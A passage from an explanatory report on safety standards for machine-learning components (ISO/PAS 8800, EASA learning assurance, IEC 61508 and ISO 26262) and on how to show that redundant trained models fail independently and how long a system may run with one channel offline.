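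The report also classifies AI by how it is used, because a model that makes a safety decision needs more evidence than one that helps engineers during development. Its architectural options include a supervisor that keeps the AI within safe limits, a switch to a backup without AI, and redundant, diverse models. ISO and IEC have since been working on ISO/IEC TS 22440, a successor that sets requirements.

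ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), *Safety and artificial intelligence*, applies to road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which experts can agree on faster than a full standard. It extends ISO 26262 to faults that enter through data and training, and covers the choice of datasets, testing, monitoring in use and the overall safety argument. This is an improvement for redundant channels because engineers must examine a shared dataset as a source of error, instead of having to fit it into an analysis designed for shared power supplies and duplicated code.

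The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is stricter. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It describes *learning assurance*, a process that covers the data, the training and the evidence that a model works on new inputs. If some uncertainty remains, a designer can add monitoring of the model's output and a switch to a conventional backup.

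In ordinary aircraft design, two independent items can sometimes each have a lower assurance level than a single item would need, much as in ISO 26262. EASA's paper excludes such reductions for items within machine-learning components until the industry has more experience. EASA also expects limits on using machine learning where the highest assurance levels apply. It followed the paper in November 2025 with a formal proposal for detailed specifications (NPA 2025-07).

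The measurements of shared errors described earlier support EASA's position, though it may seem harsh on a designer who has two genuinely different models. The designer can still use both models, but can't use the second as a reason to develop the first less carefully.

### How to show independence, and how long to run without a channel

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 require an analysis of shared causes, and the newer AI documents recommend diversity, but none of these documents sets a test that two trained models must pass to count as independent. They give no maximum α, no minimum number of test pictures and no method for counting joint misses.

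Using the hardware method instead could be badly misleading. IEC 61508 includes a checklist for estimating the beta factor from measures such as physical separation and different technology. For two channels, the worst score gives a beta of 10% for sensors and 5% for computers. In Machida's digit test, very different algorithms repeated about 70% of the neural network's errors, so a designer who used a beta of 10% for such a pair would underestimate the joint errors about sevenfold.

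A similar checklist could not provide a value for α, which has to be measured on the models in use. But a standard could prescribe how to measure it, for example by requiring a count of joint misses in each difficult condition, with an upper confidence limit.

For hardware, IEC 61508 has a general rule that covers a redundant system with a missing channel, although ZVEI found no standard for running a factory machine on one channel for a week. When a dangerous fault is detected, the system must either go to a safe state or isolate the faulty part and continue running while it is repaired. If the repair takes longer than the reliability calculation assumed, the system must go to a safe state. The standard's worked examples assume eight hours, but designers can choose another figure if their calculation supports it.

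This rule stops a designer from assuming an eight-hour repair and then letting the system run for a month without one. ISO 26262 has a related limit on how long a vehicle may stay in *emergency operation* after a fault without unreasonable risk. Again, the designer has to work out and justify the number.

Both limits come from calculations of hardware failure. Like ZVEI's one-week limit, they don't account for workers whom the remaining model fails to detect even when its computer is working properly. A repair time that satisfies the hardware calculation may therefore still be far too long.

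Neither the AI Act nor AESIA's guideline corrects this by limiting how long a system may run with a channel offline. Until a standard sets such a limit, a provider could state in the instructions for use, where it already has to declare accuracy, how often the channels miss the same worker. For each channel, it could also state how accurate the system is and how long the arm may run when that channel is offline.
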